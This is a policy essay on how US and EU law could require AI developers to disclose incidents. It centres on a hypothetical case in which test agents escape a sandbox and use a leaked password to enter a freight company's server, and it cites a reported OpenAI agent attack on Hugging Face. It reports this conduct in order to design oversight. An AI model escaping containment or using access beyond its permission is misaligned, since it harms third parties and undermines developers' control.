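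The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, on one question at one company. Four such studies a year at each of the six companies in the Accord would take about 14 full-time staff. That is not many, but they would need to understand frontier training well enough to notice what a company has left out, and the people who know most about it usually work for an AI company or used to. Excluding everyone with a recent tie to one would make audits more independent but probably less expert for a few years. Training new auditors inside the companies, alongside experienced ones, would build expertise but also lead to the friendships that Gyges complains about.

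## How a disclosure requirement could be designed

Qualified auditors are scarce, so a disclosure rule has to make companies report serious events without waiting for an inspector to find them. A hypothetical case shows how much the rule's wording matters.

In March 2027, a large frontier developer in California is testing how well an unreleased model can find flaws in software. A group of agents gets out of the test network and uses a leaked password to log in to a freight company's server. The agents copy some files, apparently looking for hints about the test, and stop when the test ends. Nobody is hurt, and the freight company notices nothing. Two days later, an engineer at the developer sees an odd connection in a log. Two days after that, the security team is sure that the developer's own agents were responsible.

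### What the current rules would require

California's SB 53 would probably not require an incident report. Nobody stole the weights or was injured, the damage is far below a billion dollars, and the agents did not deceive their developer. State officials read the law the same way after the July attack on Hugging Face. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

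The developer's quarterly summary of risks from internal use might mention the break-in, but only if the company thinks it is relevant to catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident, so its 72-hour deadline would not apply.

The European Union would probably hear about the break-in if the developer sells models there. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in Agarwal and Nene's *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The break-in might meet the last condition if the freight company's files contained personal data. The code of practice also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity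 breaches. According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, so a cautious developer would probably report this break-in too.

Neither American law appears to require the developer to tell the freight company about the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's rule that hacked companies must disclose data breaches. The freight company might therefore have to warn its customers once it found out, while the developer, which already knew, could stay silent.

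A legislature that wants a different result has at least seven choices to make:

| Choice | Under SB 53 | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Near misses as well |
| Who receives it | A state office | The affected company and other developers too |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery | A short notice within days, details later |
| What it contains | Four items, without the cause | The cause, and evidence for it |
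| What the public sees later | Anonymised yearly totals | An account of each serious case |
| How the state may use it | The attorney general may receive it | Leniency for prompt and honest reports |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely | Auditors and independent investigators |

### Harm, near misses and crossed boundaries

Harm is the easiest reporting trigger to apply, since a company usually knows whether someone has died, and it produces the fewest reports. But those reports come too late to prevent the harm. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts, also recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California.

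Companies could object that "near miss" is too vague. Almost any error by an AI agent could have caused harm in other circumstances, and a developer that reported every one would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. It would be easier to apply a rule that requires disclosure when an agent crosses a boundary. In the freight company case, the server belonged to someone else and the agents had no permission to use it. An engineer can establish both facts without estimating how much harm might have followed.

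The law would have to define some of these boundaries itself. If developers had to report only breaches of their own rules, a developer with few rules would have little to report. The law could require an individual report whenever a model enters an outsider's system without permission, copies its own weights or disables its monitoring. A quarterly count might be enough for attempts that the developer's safeguards stopped.

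The number of reports seems manageable. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year and an official spent two hours on each report, the work would take 800 hours, less than half of one person's working year. Deciding which of the 400 reports deserved an investigation would take far more skill. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

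### Recipients and deadlines

A report can go to a new AI office or to a regulator that already supervises the industry where the failure happened. Agarwal and Nene, who studied telecommunications in India, prefer to have an existing government body collect reports of AI failures in phone networks, since India has no general AI law. Its officials would understand what an outage means, and they could cover problems that the EU's definition probably leaves out, such as a model that gradually makes the service worse. But a fault in one general-purpose model could appear in banks, hospitals and phone networks at once, and each regulator might see only the failures in its own industry. There is also no obvious industry regulator to receive reports on a frontier developer's own tests.

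The affected company needs to hear first, because it can change its passwords. It also needs to know who was responsible. Hugging Face detected the July attack by itself but could not tell whose model carried it out, and GovAI wants the rules to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Other developers need to learn how the agents escaped, in case their own test networks have the same weakness.

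A fast report is usually incomplete. On the day the engineer notices the connection, the developer doesn't know whether an agent, an employee or an outside hacker made it. If the law requires a full account within 72 hours, the developer's lawyers will produce something cautious and vague. If it allows much longer, the warning comes late. Staged reporting, which the European code already uses, avoids much of this trade-off. The first notice can be two paragraphs long and may contain errors, as long as the developer has to correct them.

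### How much detail an agent report should contain

An AI agent's failure can run through hundreds of steps, any of which may contain the cause, whereas an ordinary AI failure may consist of one question and one bad answer. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent needs. They wrote about attacks by outsiders, but think that describing incidents the same way could help when the agent itself causes the trouble.

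Their list includes the agent's messages and written reasoning, the data it read and changed, the tools it used, its communication with other agents, who gave each instruction, and under whose account the agent acted. They distinguish the autonomy an agent was designed to have from the autonomy it had in practice. For example, a company may require a person to approve every outside connection, but somebody running a large test may have switched that approval off. An investigator of the freight company case would want to know both.

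Some of this evidence disappears quickly, because an agent may hold text only while it is working. EU law requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify that they must record tool use or changes to an agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six months may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack. GovAI also wants the law to specify what developers must preserve.

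Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company should store about an agent's work from the part it should disclose, because a full record would expose the developer's code and perhaps its customers' data. For standardised reports, they favour fixed categories over free text. The categories should be broad enough that each contains a reasonable number of incidents, which makes it hard to tell which company a report came from.

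Broad categories lose information. Suppose an office receives 60 reports a year and sorts them by which of four kinds of boundary was crossed. Each category then holds 15 reports on average, which hides individual companies fairly well, but an engineer could learn almost nothing from it. If the office also records five kinds of tool and three levels of autonomy, there are 60 possible combinations, with an average of one report in each. An engineer could learn much more from this table, but a rival could also identify companies more easily. If the office left out every combination with fewer than five reports to protect companies, most of the table would be blank.

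A rival could also try to defeat the rule. California's office accepts reports from the public, so a rival could file four invented reports in a rare category to bring the total to five, then subtract them from whatever the office publishes to isolate the real one. Pustozerova and colleagues describe attacks of this kind, and a cruder one in which an attacker causes an incident so that the victim has to disclose something secret. An office can reduce the first risk by publishing only incidents it has confirmed.

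Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the detail depending on whether a report is for publication, for reproducing the incident or for a court case. In the freight company case, the public table might list the incident as "unauthorised access to an outside system, no injury", while an investigator could read the agents' messages.

### Regular reports on internal use

Incident reports describe only what has gone wrong. A developer might give its unreleased models a great deal of freedom for months without an accident, and officials may want to know about that before one happens. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require regular summaries of the risk from internal use but do not specify their contents in detail.

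Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list. It covers what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, the safeguards around them, and who controls them inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies will resist some of the items and give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
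- how the internal models' abilities differ, in broad terms, from those of its public models;
- what safeguards it applies to them;
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

Under one proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a general summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. For example, the public might learn that a company uses internal models to write code and generate training data, and a regulator might learn which part of the training process those models run without supervision.

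Publishing some figures could harm safety as well as profits. If a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to automated research, its rivals may rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough or rescaled figure and sharing the exact one only with people bound to secrecy. Details of safeguards need similar care, because they could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade those safeguards. But the same details are useful to a friendly tester. For example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses.

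Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may be unable to verify these reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. This seems optimistic, since METR noticed the gap between Anthropic's public and private statements about its research only because it could read both. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company expecting to publish its findings may avoid looking too closely at its own practices. Keeping the report confidential reduces that temptation but does not remove it, because the company may fear the regulator more than any other reader.

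Even a good quarterly report might not mention the break-in at the freight company. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do important work inside an AI company, such as writing its training code. A model that is only taking a test arguably isn't doing such work, so the law should separately require companies to report incidents.

### Who decides what a company may black out

When a document is due for publication, the company can usually decide for itself which passages are trade secrets. In September 2025, two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh proposed two changes to the bills then before four state legislatures.

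The first approach would limit what a company may hide. A developer could not cite trade secrecy to black out anything "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or about how the company manages them. It could still black out the same passage for another reason, such as national security. The law could also name material that always stays secret, such as model weights, and material that companies must always disclose, such as enough detail about a safety test for readers to judge it.

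The second proposal would let the state challenge a redaction:

1. The developer sends the attorney general the passages it wants to remove, with its reasons.
2. The attorney general compares them with the legal standard. The law could make this review compulsory or optional.
3. If the attorney general disagrees, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the version that results.

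Suppose the developer in the invented case has a new safety test that rivals could copy from a one-sentence description. The attorney general might object that readers can't judge the model if the developer leaves out the whole test. The developer could offer to publish the test's results, its known error rate and a statement from an outside expert who has examined the method. The public would then learn roughly how far to trust the test without competitors finding out how it works.

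Other industries already work under rules like this. Under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, a company may have to justify to the government why it should be allowed to keep information secret, and members of the public can petition for a challenge. Hattingh found similar procedures in several states' rules on fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. These precedents show that a review is feasible, though Hattingh gives no figures on how often officials use it. Chemicals are probably also easier to review. An official can ask whether competitors already know that a product contains a certain ingredient, but would find it harder to judge whether one paragraph about a testing method would give a rival a useful idea.

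Companies would probably object first to the burden. Hattingh replies that, unless somebody contests a redaction, the first proposal would affect a developer only when the developer itself believes that the public needs the secret, that it cannot inform the public in any other way, and that no other ground for redaction applies. This is a good answer if the first proposal stands alone, but a weaker one if it is combined with the second, because the attorney general can then contest the redaction and the company has to predict what that office will think.

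Developers might also object to the choice of reviewer. The attorney general enforces SB 53, so a company would be sending its most sensitive passages to the office most likely to sue it. Hattingh allows for an independent administrative body instead. Such a body would cost more, but companies would probably give it franker explanations. Its staff could also read the passages on the company's premises, as auditors do.

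A more serious weakness is that a reviewer cannot restore information the company never included. Hattingh says the rule would not burden developers, in part because they can choose what goes into a safety framework. But a company could use that freedom to avoid the rule by describing its tests so vaguely that nothing needs blacking out. A review of redactions therefore works only if the law also specifies what the document must contain.

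California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes neither proposal. Its redaction clause has no public-interest exception and no procedure for challenging redactions. Adding the exception now would cost little, but adding it later might require the state to compensate companies under takings law.

### Using a report against the company

A company that expects its report to become evidence in a lawsuit will have a lawyer write it. GovAI recommends pilot schemes that offer a safe harbour for early and candid reports. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation, where EU law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the people who report, and requires identifying details to be removed. This shows that a duty to report can be combined with leniency, but the aviation example mainly concerns individuals, such as a pilot who admits a mistake and needs protection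 from an employer. An AI developer is a large company that may have saved money by skipping a safeguard.

Full immunity would be unfair to the freight company, which may have to pay for an investigation and warn its customers. A narrower safe harbour could protect a developer from state fines over an incident it reported promptly and fully, but leave the freight company free to sue. The developer's logs would remain available as evidence, whether or not it filed a report. Lawyers would then have less reason to water down the report, since a court could get the same facts from the logs.

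Legislators could also offer developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure. Hattingh describes a proposed federal law on AI liability under which a developer must make a public disclosure to qualify for a safe harbour. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are "unrelated to the safety" of the product. Because the developer chooses whether to accept the offer, this approach reduces the risk of a successful takings claim, but the developers with the most to hide may decline it.

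### Missing and false reports

If a company never files a report, officials have nothing to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

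The maximum fine of $1 million per violation gives companies little extra reason to disclose. In the earlier invented example, disclosing an incident cost $10 million and being caught hiding it cost $30 million, so the company would disclose only if the chance of exposure was above 33 percent. A $1 million fine for concealment would lower that threshold to 32 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent would take a fine of $70 million. A state that does not want fines that large has to make exposure more likely.

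Audits, which California's November recommendations would make compulsory, are one way to check whether companies report their incidents. An auditor already on site can compare a company's incident reports with its internal alerts and ask why some alerts did not lead to reports. Regulators can also compare reports from different sources. If a freight company reports a break-in from an address that belongs to an AI developer and the developer has filed nothing, the regulator has good reason to ask questions.

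For serious incidents and near misses, GovAI recommends a mandatory independent investigation. The law should define the scope of these investigations. Mission Local reports that the outside researchers who investigated the July attack agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. An investigator with a legal mandate could examine both. GovAI also wants developers to produce a plan for fixing what went wrong, and regulators to check that they carry it out.

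Under California's recommendations, companies would also need independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power would make early reporting more useful, because officials who learned that agents were still attacking a company could order them shut down. It could also make developers more reluctant to report, since a hasty first notice might lead the state to shut down a product. Officials could reduce that fear by using the power only while a danger continues, which would exclude the freight company case because the agents had already stopped.

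### The freight company case under a layered rule

A layered rule would give each recipient only what it needs, as soon as it can use it. The schedule below counts days from the break-in, so the engineer notices the connection on day 2 and the security team is certain on day 4. The 72-hour deadline comes from New York, and the 90-day period comes from the practice of disclosing software flaws. The other dates are suggestions.

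| Day | Recipient | What it receives | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Freight company | The time, server, account and files involved, and a person to call | The model and the test |
| 5 | Regulator | A short notice of what happened, whether the agents are still active, and which records the developer has preserved | Technical details |
| 5 | Auditor | A hash of the preserved logs | Their contents, for now |
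| 14 | Other developers, through a neutral go-between | How the agents got out | The developer's name and the model's test scores |
| 14 to 45 | Auditor | Access on the premises to the logs, the test instructions and the staff | Training methods and weights, unless they bear on the cause |
| 60 | Regulator | The cause, the plan for repairs and the auditor's findings | The raw logs, which stay with the developer |
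| 90 | Public | The developer's name, what happened, the cause, the repairs and the auditor's conclusion | Passages that pass a redaction review |

The freight company gets the warning on day 3, a day before the developer is certain. If the warning is wrong, the company will have changed a password unnecessarily, but if the developer waits for proof, somebody else may use the leaked password in the meantime. The law should also leave the freight company free to talk about the break-in, because otherwise the developer would control the public account until day 90.

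If the agents escaped through a flaw in software that many companies use, the software's maker needs to know before the other developers so that it can prepare a fix. On day 14, the go-between might then warn developers only that a certain type of network connection is unsafe. Rivals may still guess which developer was involved, but they would learn its name on day 90 anyway, so a correct guess would reveal it at most about eleven weeks early.

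The public account should name the developer because its agents entered a third party's system. If the safeguards had stopped them at the edge of the test network, the case could have gone into the quarterly count without the developer's name. This difference gives developers a reason to improve their containment, but also a reason to report a real escape as a contained one, so an auditor should examine some of the cases reported as contained.

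The account could be short and still satisfy Failure Transparency better than any current American law does. It might explain that the agents could reach the internet through a service for downloading software, that an employee had switched off an alarm to speed up the test, and that the developer has since closed the connection and restored the alarm. None of this would help a rival train a model. The regulator and auditor would have seen the evidence behind the account, and the freight company could check it against its own records.

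This schedule starts only because an engineer happened to look at a log. A developer that monitored only a fifth of its test runs would probably have missed the break-in and had nothing to report. California's recommendations would let the state set baseline standards, which could, for example, require developers to monitor every test in which agents might reach an outside network.
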